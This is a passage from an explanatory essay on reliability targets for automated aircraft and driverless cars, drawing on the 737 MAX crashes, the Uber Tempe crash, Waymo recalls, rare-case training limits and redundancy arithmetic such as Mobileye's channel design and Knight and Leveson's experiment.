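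That is too strict, because most mishandled malfunctions would not kill anyone. The share that would, *s*, makes an enormous difference:

| Share of unresolved malfunctions that would be fatal | Failures allowed, if malfunctions may use the whole budget | Failures allowed, if they may use a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 11 million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 110,000 | 1 in 1.1 million |
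| 1 in 100 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 110,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 11,000 |

The middle column generously assumes that the automation prevents every fatal accident that happens today and causes new ones only by mishandling malfunctions. The right-hand column gives malfunctions the share of accidents that British regulators attributed to aircraft systems in the 1960s. Nobody knows which row is correct. The 20% figure is also more than ten years old, and newer aircraft may have fewer faults.

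Aircraft malfunctions as a group are common, unlike most rare situations on the road. A pilot who flies 20,000 hours, averaging 2.4 hours a flight, will deal with about 1,700 of them, and the world's airlines have about 7 million a year. Engineers could soon measure how well a computer handles the usual ones. These often have a checklist, which a computer could follow faster than a person.

The difficult malfunctions are the unusual ones. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that pilots generally manage malfunctions successfully, but it was particularly concerned about failures that have no checklist or only partly match one. Suppose a computer resolved every malfunction that has a checklist and lost the aircraft in every one that doesn't. It would match today's accident rate only if no more than one malfunction in 1.1 million lacked a checklist. A system could therefore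 handle the malfunctions its engineers had tested almost perfectly and still be much more dangerous than a crew.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, followed from a mistaken assumption about how pilots would respond to a failure. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing, seemed dangerously high. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The MAX had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time, so one faulty sensor could activate it.

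The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed Boeing's safety assessment in 2019. Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", and had assumed that pilots would notice the nose going down and correct it within seconds, using the control column and the trim controls, which move the stabiliser. Boeing had tested the nose-down movement with pilots in a simulator, but without the sensor fault that could cause it. That fault would also have set off several other warnings.

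On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor activated MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia. The crew switched off the electric trim, which disabled MCAS, and completed the flight. The next day, a different crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX just after take-off. The crew knew about MCAS from the first accident and switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser by hand. They switched the electric trim back on, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

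The "major" rating allowed this fault once per 100,000 hours. For it to cause a crash no more than once per billion hours, crews could fail to handle it at most once in 10,000 times. Crews failed on two of the three flights known to have had the fault. Three flights are too few to estimate a rate, but if crews had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each time, the chance of two or more failures in three flights would have been about 3 in 100 million.

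A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out the design, however unlikely the failure was, because a single sensor could cause it. The software did what its designers intended. The problem was in the requirements, so checking the code against them would not have revealed it.

Endsley (2019), testifying to Congress for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, argued that better pilot training cannot make up for poor design in the long run. She described an experiment that recreated an earlier accident involving automation, in which 10 of 12 pilots made the same error. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and limited how often it can activate. Congress passed an aircraft certification law in 2020, and the FAA now emphasises that manufacturers should document how quickly they expect pilots to respond to failures.

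The MAX accidents show that pilots do not always correct failures, so an analysis that assumes they will can be badly wrong. But the same failure would be at least as dangerous on an aircraft without pilots, unless its automation could recognise that a sensor was wrong. The first Lion Air crew survived because they could switch off a system acting on false information.

### US Airways Flight 1549

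On 15 January 2009 an Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all their thrust at about 2,800 feet. The crew's checklist for this was designed for a failure at high altitude, with much more time to restart the engines, and they got through only about a third of it. Captain Chesley Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, before reaching that step, which kept the electrical systems fully powered. He judged that he could not reach a runway and landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived.

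This was one of the malfunctions that no procedure fully covered. The crew understood the procedure's purpose, saw that they didn't have time for most of it, and chose a landing place that no flight plan would include. An automated system could have done the same only if its developers had anticipated a low-altitude double engine failure over a city, or if it could work out a response to a situation they had not anticipated.

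The flight doesn't clearly show that people handle such emergencies better than machines. In simulations for the accident investigation, pilots who turned back as soon as the birds hit could reach a runway. When investigators added 35 seconds for the crew to assess the situation, the aircraft did not reach one. A computer could have calculated the gliding distance almost at once and might still have had the option of landing at an airport. One success is also little evidence of how often crews would succeed, and other crews might have tried to turn back.

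### Flying with fewer pilots

Manufacturers are more likely to remove one pilot than both. The first step, called extended minimum-crew operations, would let one pilot rest during the cruise on long flights while the other flies alone. The second would have a single pilot fly the whole trip. Airbus and Dassault have worked on the first step, which would let airlines fly long routes with fewer pilots. Pilots' unions, including ALPA, oppose both steps and argue that two rested pilots in the cockpit are an essential safeguard.

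Earlier NASA research gave the unions some support. *Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) reported that the researchers concluded human pilots remain critical, especially in unusual situations.

In a study published in 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) could not show that cruising with one pilot at the controls would be as safe as today's operations, given current cockpit designs. Its concerns included a pilot who falls asleep or becomes ill, the loss of a second person to catch mistakes, and the time a resting colleague needs to wake up and understand a problem. EASA had even less basis for accepting a single pilot throughout the flight. A redesigned cockpit might still be safe enough, but manufacturers would have to prove it.

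Since only 10% of fatal accidents happen in cruise, the benchmark for that phase is very roughly one fatal accident per 100 million hours. Suppose, as a round figure, that a pilot collapses once per million hours. If the automation and the resting colleague failed to save the aircraft after one collapse in 100, pilot collapse alone would cause as many fatal accidents in cruise as all causes do now.

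### When the machine is the backup

Garmin Autoland reverses the usual arrangement by using automation to cover a rare failure of the human pilot. It is an emergency system for smaller aircraft, many of which fly with only one pilot. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start itself if the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport, warns air traffic control by radio, lands the aircraft and brings it to a stop.

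Autoland's first complete use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air landed near Denver after losing cabin pressure. According to the aircraft's operator, the two pilots had put on oxygen masks and stayed conscious throughout. Autoland had started automatically, and they decided to leave it in control. The flight showed that the system can complete a landing outside a test programme, but it did not involve rescuing an aircraft whose pilot had collapsed.

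A backup of this kind can be useful even if it is far less reliable than a replacement would need to be. If a lone pilot collapses and no passenger can fly, nearly everyone on board will probably die. A system that lands safely nine times out of ten would prevent most of those deaths, provided that it seldom takes over when it shouldn't. If such collapses happen about once per million flight hours, the backup would be needed only that often, while a system that replaced an airline crew would have to handle a malfunction about every 12 hours.

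## Why learned systems fail in rare situations

Training gives each situation roughly the weight it has in the data, so a learned component can do very well on average and still perform poorly in the rare situations that use up much of the failure budget. An engineer who writes driving rules by hand can instead spend as much time on a rare situation as on a common one.

### What training rewards

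A learned component is usually a neural network, a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one to recognise objects, engineers run it on labelled images and measure its errors. A program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the average error, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

Suppose one training image in a million shows a person carrying a mattress across a road. A network that gets all of these images wrong and everything else right is 99.9999% accurate, and correcting the fault would add only 0.0001 percentage points. A change that raised overall accuracy by 0.001 points by telling vans from lorries better would reduce the average error ten times as much. A large network can often learn both, but the mattress images have very little influence on its training. Engineers can make some errors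 count for more, but only in situations they have already thought of and labelled.

The network also has few examples to generalise from. A collection of ten million images would contain about ten mattress carriers. If all ten were on the same sunny street, the network might rely on the street and miss a mattress carrier somewhere else at night.

A classifier can confidently mislabel an object that appears nowhere in its training data. Many classifiers divide 100% of their confidence among a fixed list of categories, even if the object belongs to none of them. Nothing in training teaches the network to spread its confidence evenly in such cases, so it may label the object a bicycle with 95% confidence. Engineers can add a category for unknown objects, but then the rest of the system needs a safe way to respond to them.

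### The curse of rarity

The long-tail calculation above concerned situations that engineers have not yet seen, but rare situations are also hard to learn when the data includes them. Liu and Feng (2024) call this the "curse of rarity" in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, a commentary in *Nature Communications*. As dangerous events become rarer, a larger share of the data carries no information about them, and estimates of how to improve the network become noisier.

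The noise arises because each training step uses only a small batch of examples. With batches of 1,000, a one-in-a-million situation appears about once every 1,000 steps. Even then, the other 999 examples in the batch pull the parameters in other directions.

Suppose that one training example in a million is rare, and that each rare example pushes a certain parameter up by 1, while each ordinary example pushes it up or down by 1 at random. After a million examples, the random pushes will typically have moved the parameter by about 1,000 (the square root of a million) in one direction or the other, while the one rare example will have moved it up by 1. The steady push from rare examples matches the random drift only after a trillion examples, a million of them rare. If engineers could train on rare examples alone, the first one would push the parameter in the right direction.

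Liu and Feng prove a more general result. They assume that ordinary examples have no effect on the estimate on average, but that each one typically shifts it as much as a rare example does. If one example in 10^*r* is rare, an estimate from all the data has at least 10^*r* times the variance (the square of the typical random error) of an estimate from only the rare examples. For one in a million, that is a million times the variance and a thousand times the typical error, as in the example above. Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity because they define rarity as the logarithm *r*, but the variance is only ten times as large when a situation is ten times less frequent.

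These assumptions fit the beginning of training best, as Liu and Feng acknowledge. Once a network handles ordinary examples well, those examples change it much less, and a badly misjudged rare example has relatively more influence. The theorem is more useful for explaining why rare situations are hard to learn than for predicting how much data a developer will need.

Training only on rare examples would avoid much of the noise, but someone has to find them first. Liu and Feng's preprint *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) points out that crashes alone are not enough, because the network also needs near misses in which the car did the right thing. Existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1, according to the 2024 commentary, while the ratios in safety-critical perception often exceed a million to 1. The problem gets worse as cars become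 safer, because they produce fewer failures to learn from.

### How much worse driving models do on rare cases

*CoLT-Drive* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Nvidia researchers, found that training on ordinary driving can make a model worse in unusual situations. The researchers inserted 50 types of rare obstacle into 29 driving scenes to make 3,536 test images. For each image, a model had to choose a speed action, such as slowing down, and a steering action, such as keeping to the lane. Human reviewers had decided which combinations were acceptable.

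The researchers further trained a small general-purpose model that handles images and text on about 200,000 samples from driving logs. Its accuracy rose from 12.4% to 58.3% on ordinary driving but fell from 50.3% to 32.4% on the rare obstacles. The ordinary and rare scores aren't comparable with each other because they come from different scenes and labels, but the same training caused both changes.

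Most of the accuracy loss was in scenes that called for a reaction. In the half of the images that kept the surrounding traffic, accuracy fell from 38% to 17% on obstacles blocking the whole road, but only from 91% to 88% on harmless distractions. The model seems to have learned that it is usually right to carry on. Inserted objects can look artificial, but the training also reduced accuracy on 75 real images of unusual scenes, from 49.3% to 30.7%. These results don't measure crash risk, because the models did not drive a vehicle.

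*Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation* (2026) reports a smaller effect in a model that plans routes through city streets. About 14.5% of rare episodes were among the hardest for the model, compared with 4.9% of all episodes. But three quarters of the hardest episodes were not rare.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which over 90% of autonomous vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. The paper rightly concludes that testers should not concentrate only on edge cases, but rare situations could still be much more dangerous per mile than ordinary driving. If unusual conditions made up 0.1% of miles and 10% of crashes, crashes would be about 110 times as frequent per mile in those conditions as in ordinary ones. The 90% figure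 also includes crashes of every severity, and the proportion could be different for fatal ones.

### Why accuracy per frame is not safety per hour

Researchers often measure perception software by the share of images it gets right, but parity with humans depends on failures per mile or hour. At ten frames a second, a camera produces 36,000 frames an hour, and software that is right 99.99% of the time gets 3.6 of them wrong. Human drivers average about one death per 3.3 million hours. Over that many hours, the software would get about 12 million frames wrong.

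For the car to match human drivers, nearly all of those errors would have to be harmless, and many would be. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian for a tenth of a second, software that tracks objects between frames can fill the gap.

Errors that last for many frames are much more dangerous than errors in a single frame. Consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so a network that misreads a strange object once will probably misread it again. If each frame instead had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, ten wrong frames in a row would essentially never happen.

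Two cars can therefore have the same frame accuracy and very different levels of safety. Suppose both are right on 99.99% of frames. One makes 3.6 isolated mistakes an hour. The other makes all its mistakes in runs of 100 frames, so it misjudges something for ten seconds about once every 28 hours of driving, or every 830 miles at 30 miles per hour.

Frame accuracy is also too coarse to show whether a car meets the parity target. If one failure in ten is fatal, a car at parity can fail once per 10 million miles, or once per 12 billion frames. Ten-second failures at this rate would lower frame accuracy by less than a millionth of a percentage point. Liu and Feng add that a dangerous run of errors is much rarer than a single error, and so harder to learn from.

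#### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software did in those seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

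| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
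| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

People often cross roads away from crossings, but less often with a bicycle in the dark. Uber's software never classified the woman who did so as a pedestrian. Each time its classification of her changed, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. Uber's engineers had also made no provision for jaywalkers.

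The car was about 350 feet away when it first detected her. Even within the limits Uber had set on hard braking, it could have stopped in roughly 135 feet. But the software identified the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid her within those limits. It then waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had added because of false alarms. After that it planned only a gentle slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

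The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road while she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as allowed even when a crash is unavoidable. Uber also began leaving the Volvo's own emergency braking on during tests. These changes show that much of the failure came from rules people had written, although it began with the classifier's misclassifications.

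### The fleet effect

A driverless fleet meets rare situations far more often than any one driver does. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week by March 2026. At that rate, the fleet meets a once-per-million-mile situation about four times a week and a once-per-100-million-mile situation about twice a year.

Human drivers differ, so a situation that defeats one may not defeat another. All the cars in a driverless fleet run much the same software, so a weakness in one is usually a weakness in all. If the cars always fail in a situation that arises once per million miles, and engineers take eight weeks to fix the fault, the fleet will fail about 32 times in that period. The engineers can then correct every car within days, which nobody can do with human drivers. But an update can also give every car a new fault, and one event can trigger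 the same weakness in many cars on the same day.

#### Stopped school buses, 2025

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on while the signals were still active. In its recall filing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), Waymo traced this to a software release of 20 August.

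Waymo had already programmed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software sometimes classed a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off to clear the road. Waiting for a school bus and staying out of its way are both reasonable rules, and they conflicted only in uncommon situations, even though school buses are common. The conflict had not shown up before the update.

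The first known case was on 22 September, and Waymo finished installing a correction on 17 November, eight weeks later. The correction made the vehicles prioritize waiting for the bus over getting out of its way. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

Waymo's cars still passed school buses after the correction. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent a remote assistant in Michigan a message asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past.

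Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop, so the car did no worse than much of the traffic around it. The remote assistant, whose job was to help when the software was uncertain, misjudged this situation. The NTSB is still investigating.

#### The San Francisco power cut, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described cars standing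 in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's software could handle a single dark traffic signal with occasional help, but it ran into trouble when thousands went dark together. Waymo had designed the confirmation requests as a precaution for a smaller fleet, and says they had worked in smaller outages. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks. This is a serious problem for cars that depend on remote help. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Remote staff may find such a jam hard to clear if they deal with each car separately.

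Waymo paused its service in the area and had its cars pull over so that it could return them to their depots in groups. It later began giving the whole fleet information about regional outages so that cars could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures.

#### Freeway construction zones, 2026

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs marking freeway ramps as closed and into planned construction zones. The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists one such event on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned about closures and responded to them.

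On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day and began resuming it on 25 June.

The resulting recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo changed the software to recognise freeway construction better, give it more weight against other hazards, and slow down when the car might be in a construction zone. The company also improved its information about planned closures and made more remote help available. This was its second recall in just over a month (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones*, 2026). In May, NHTSA (2026) received a filing about Waymo cars that might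 slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads.

Construction zones make up a large share of the unusual driving clips in *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset for training and testing driving models, but they vary a great deal. For example, the measures Waymo took after ramp closures in Phoenix did not prevent its cars from driving between cones in California. A developer who counted "construction zone" as a single kind of situation would underestimate how much there was to fix.

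### How far better data and models shrink the problem

In 2024, Liu and Feng suggested three remedies: more data about rare events, models that generalise and reason better, and fewer dangerous situations. Developers are working on all three, and there is more reason for optimism now than there was then.

#### More rare examples

Large fleets now collect rare examples much faster than early test programmes could, but even Waymo's fleet encounters only a couple of examples a year of a situation that occurs once per 100 million miles.

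Waymo has released some of its collection to researchers as *WOD-E2E* (2025), which contains 4,021 clips, about 12 hours, of situations that each occur less than 0.03% of the time. That limit is not very strict. If it refers to the share of clips, a situation right at the limit would come up about once every ten hours, or every 300 miles at 30 miles per hour. Good results on these clips would be weak evidence that a system can handle situations thousands of times rarer.

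Finding useful clips also takes a lot of work. *nuReasoning* began with more than 100,000 half-minute clips that engineers had already filtered. An automatic evaluation still classed 44.3% of them as normal driving. Human experts then rejected nearly a fifth of the clips that passed this screening, and the final dataset has 20,000 clips.

Computers can generate scenes that fleets seldom or never record. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes a method that trains a driving model against simulated road users whose behaviour is unlikely but physically plausible. Vehicles come closer together in its simulations than in recorded traffic, and the method also finds failures other than crashes, such as stalling at a junction. Generated scenes directly reduce the shortage of examples, but a generator can leave out situations that its designers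 did not think of or that its data did not contain.

#### Models that know more about the world

A model trained on a wide range of images and text may recognise a mattress on the road even if no driving log contains one. It is difficult to teach the model to drive without losing that knowledge. Tang and colleagues made some progress by training a copy of their small model on driving, blending its parameters with those of the original, and then adding small trainable parts for different types of driving decision.

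Accuracy on rare obstacles rose to 60.8%, compared with 50.3% for the original model and 32.4% after ordinary driving training. Accuracy on ordinary driving was 52.8%, a little below the 58.3% after ordinary training. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.0% on rare obstacles without special training, but large models like it need more memory and computing power than a car usually has. The table gives the percentage of acceptable answers for the images that kept the surrounding traffic.

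| What the scene contains | Original small model | After ordinary driving training | With Nvidia's method | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living things | 36.2 | 29.3 | 82.5 | 91.7 |
| Other objects, often passable | 30.0 | 11.2 | 22.2 | 64.8 |
| Road hazards | 35.6 | 10.9 | 37.9 | 79.3 |
| Full blockages | 38.3 | 16.9 | 69.7 | 81.0 |
| Harmless distractions | 91.0 | 88.3 | 83.7 | 91.5 |

The gains from Nvidia's method are uneven. The model slowed down in about 85% of the test images, which works well for people and blocked roads, but it often steered wrongly around objects it could have passed. It kept its speed in nearly half of the ordinary driving samples, so it was not simply cautious everywhere.

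Even GPT-5.5 chose an unacceptable action in 17% of the images. This is not a failure rate per encounter, because a car has many chances to correct a bad choice, but errors about strange objects tend to persist. For 100 kinds of rare situation, the acceptable failure rate was one in 1,000, so better models will have to cut their mistakes by far more than half.

A developer can sometimes fix many rare failures by adding one missing skill. *RAD-LAD* (2026) compares two planning programs that both drive almost as well as a human expert in ordinary simulated scenes. In harder scenes, one trailed the expert by about twice as much as the other. The researchers attribute the difference to abilities the weaker program lacked, such as changing lanes and replanning a route. This supports the earlier point that the length of the long tail depends partly on the system.

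#### Models that reason before acting

Some newer driving models produce text describing the scene and what the car should do before they plan its path. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested such models on scenes of roadworks, accidents, bad weather and other unusual conditions. Paths planned by UniAD, an older model without this kind of reasoning, differed from a reference path by 10.9 metres on average, compared with 2.5 metres for Nvidia's Alpamayo 2, which reasons first.

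This is a large improvement, though reasoning may not explain all of it, because the models also differ in age and training data. One reasoning model, AutoVLA, had an average error of 22 metres, the worst of the seven driving models in that comparison. Wagner and colleagues also scored each plan against several acceptable and unacceptable manoeuvres. On average, most models scored in the range for plans that ignore an instruction or drive at the wrong speed.

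The models' planned paths also often failed to match their written reasoning. Depending on the model, the path differed from at least one stated action in 50% to 97% of scenes, including 86% for Alpamayo 2, which planned the best paths. When the two disagreed, the reasoning was usually better, and a simple program that carried out the stated actions typically improved the plan. This suggests that the models have learned more about rare situations than their driving shows, and that developers could improve the driving quickly. This mismatch also means that a sensible explanation is poor evidence that the car will act sensibly. When the researchers turned the reasoning into nonsense, the planned paths changed only slightly.

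#### Fewer surprises

Developers can also reduce how often a car meets a situation it handles badly, which lowers *r* in the failure budget. Waymo does this with better information about planned freeway closures, since a car that avoids a closed ramp does not have to recognise the signs in front of it. This works only when somebody knows about the hazard in advance and the information reaches the car in time, so it would not have helped with the pedestrian in Tempe.

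## Backup channels, monitors and safe stops

If a learned component will always fail in some rare situations, a developer can add other parts to catch its failures. Each part can then fail far more often than the whole car is allowed to, as long as the parts rarely fail at the same time.

### Two channels

A channel is a set of sensors and software that can do a job on its own. Suppose a car has two channels for detecting obstacles and brakes if either one detects an obstacle. Each channel misses 1 dangerous obstacle in 10,000. If the channels fail independently, both miss the same obstacle 1 time in 10,000 × 10,000, or 1 in 100 million. A single channel would have to become 10,000 times more reliable to do as well.

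Now suppose that 1% of each channel's misses come from something that disables both, such as dense fog or a fault in a shared power supply. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Each channel misses 1 in 10,000 obstacles, so shared causes make both miss about 1 in a million. That is a hundred times the rate from independent misses alone, which is 1 in 100 million and adds little to the total.

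| Share of each channel's failures that have a common cause | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.01% | 1 in 50 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 9 million |
| 1% | 1 in 1 million |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 |

Once shared failures dominate, improving the channels helps less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. If 1% of each channel's failures are shared, making both channels ten times as reliable reduces joint failures about tenfold instead of a hundredfold. Engineers would gain nearly as much just by cutting the shared portion from 1% to 0.1%. Adding a third channel that fog also blinds would hardly help.

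A car that brakes whenever either of its two channels reports an obstacle will also brake for the false alarms of both. With three channels, it can brake only when at least two report an obstacle.

### Mobileye's argument

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems to car makers, has based its design on this arithmetic. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets a target of one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of its estimate of the human rate, one per million hours. That estimate of the human rate is about three times the round figure used here. Checking the target by driving would take at least 30 billion miles.

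One proposed design uses three subsystems that rely on different technologies and are developed independently. Each classifies the current situation as dangerous or safe, and the car follows the majority. It misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it, and it reacts to a danger that isn't there (a "ghost") only if at least two report it. Braking hard for a ghost can cause a crash with the car behind.

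Three subsystems form three pairs. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most *p* per hour, independently of the others, a given pair fails together with probability at most *p*², so the chance that the vote misses a danger is at most 3*p*². Ghosts add the same amount, for a total of 6*p*². To allow for some dependence, the paper multiplies this by a factor *c*, the most by which joint failures can exceed what independence predicts:

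chance of a dangerous error per hour ≤ 6*cp*²

With *c* = 1, each subsystem can make each type of error once per 77,000 hours and the whole system still meets the target of one in a billion. The paper therefore concludes that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving, instead of a billion, would be enough to check each subsystem.

If *c* is 100, *p* has to be only ten times lower than if *c* were 1. But engineers have to know *c*, and 100,000 hours is too short to measure it. A subsystem that misses a danger once per 77,000 hours will miss about one in that time, which reveals almost nothing about whether its misses coincide with another's. Even if *c* were 100, a given pair would fail together only about once per 60 million hours. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues more generally that experiments cannot justify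 assuming independence at such low failure rates.

Mobileye's case for independence therefore rests on how the sensors work. Radar copes with bad weather but can be confused by irrelevant metal objects. Cameras are less easily confused by such objects, but fog, heavy rain and snow affect them, as they do lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that in such weather a camera will tend to miss objects, while lidar will tend to report objects that aren't there because it detects particles in the air. Because these errors differ, they would not combine to outvote the third subsystem.

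This argument makes some independence plausible, but it does not show that *c* is close to 1. Koopman praised Mobileye for stating its assumptions openly but was sceptical of this one, according to an article on MacSurfer. Using different sensors also does not prevent mistakes in the software that uses their results, which is where Uber's car failed in Tempe.

#### How the target changed

Mobileye now describes two channels instead of three subsystems. According to *True Redundancy*, one uses only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, and each builds a full model of the car's surroundings. The company says that checking them separately takes tens of thousands of hours of data, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that merges its sensor data first. This is the same square-root saving as in 2017 and depends on the same assumption.

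Mobileye's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, a post by its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares the channels to two smartphones with different operating systems, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. It also explains why he wanted the system to be a thousand times better than human drivers. He put the human rate at one injury accident per 50,000 hours, based on 6 million injury accidents a year in the United States. That figure is close to the number of all police-reported crashes, most of which injure nobody. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving five hours a day, would have ten accidents a day if it only matched his human rate, one a day if it were ten times better, and about one a quarter if it were a thousand times better. He based his target on how many accidents one company can survive.

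By 2024, the stated requirement was much closer to parity. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) calls for a failure rate no higher than the human rate and the elimination of "unreasonable risk". Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* (2025) reports Shashua's examples of the distinction. Failing to deal with a baby lying on the road would be an unreasonable risk, while two tyres going flat at once would be a reasonable one. The second requirement stops a developer from using a good average failure rate to excuse a failure that anyone could have foreseen.

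According to Mobileye's *Autonomous Decisions*, the target in the company's dealings with car makers is 10 million hours between failures. Two fully independent channels could reach this if each failed about once every 3,200 hours.

### Do separately built channels fail separately?

The classic test of independence involved only software. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) examined a method in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter picks the majority answer.

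Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more random cases and compared the answers with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

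Six of the versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If they had failed independently, we would expect about 130 cases in which two or more failed, and less than one in which three or more did. In fact, two or more failed in 1,255 cases, and three or more failed in 704 of those. In two cases, eight versions failed together.

An average version failed on about 700 of the million cases, and an average pair failed together on about 13, so a second version would have reduced failures by a factor of about 50. That is a large improvement, but multiplying the versions' failure rates would have predicted a factor of nearly 2,000. On average, slightly under 2% of a version's failures coincided with those of any one other version, which is not far from the 1% in the example above.

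Some pairs were much worse. One version from Virginia failed 323 times, and a version from California failed in every one of those cases too. Using the two as backups for each other would have been no more reliable than using the Virginia version alone.

Knight and Leveson traced some of the shared failures to subtle misunderstandings. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is untrue when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. These misunderstandings did not come from the specification. The program written by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

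The programs were short and mostly written by people with less than a year of work experience, and the researchers themselves said the result might not extend to other software. Supporters of multi-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had described it inaccurately. They claimed only that engineers can't calculate the benefit of backup versions by assuming that the versions fail independently, not that backup versions are useless.

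The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions of a program now that large language models have cut the cost of writing them. If one model writes every version, though, the same errors may well appear in several of them.

#### Why hard situations are a common cause

Two channels can fail together even if they share no parts, software or programmers, because the same situations may be hard for both. Suppose that each channel misses 1 obstacle in 10,000 overall, but that all its misses occur among the strangest 1% of obstacles. Each channel then misses 1 in 100 of those. Even if the two channels' misses are independent among the strange obstacles, both channels miss 1 in 10,000 of them, which is 1 in a million of all obstacles. The result is the same as if 1% of failures had a common cause.

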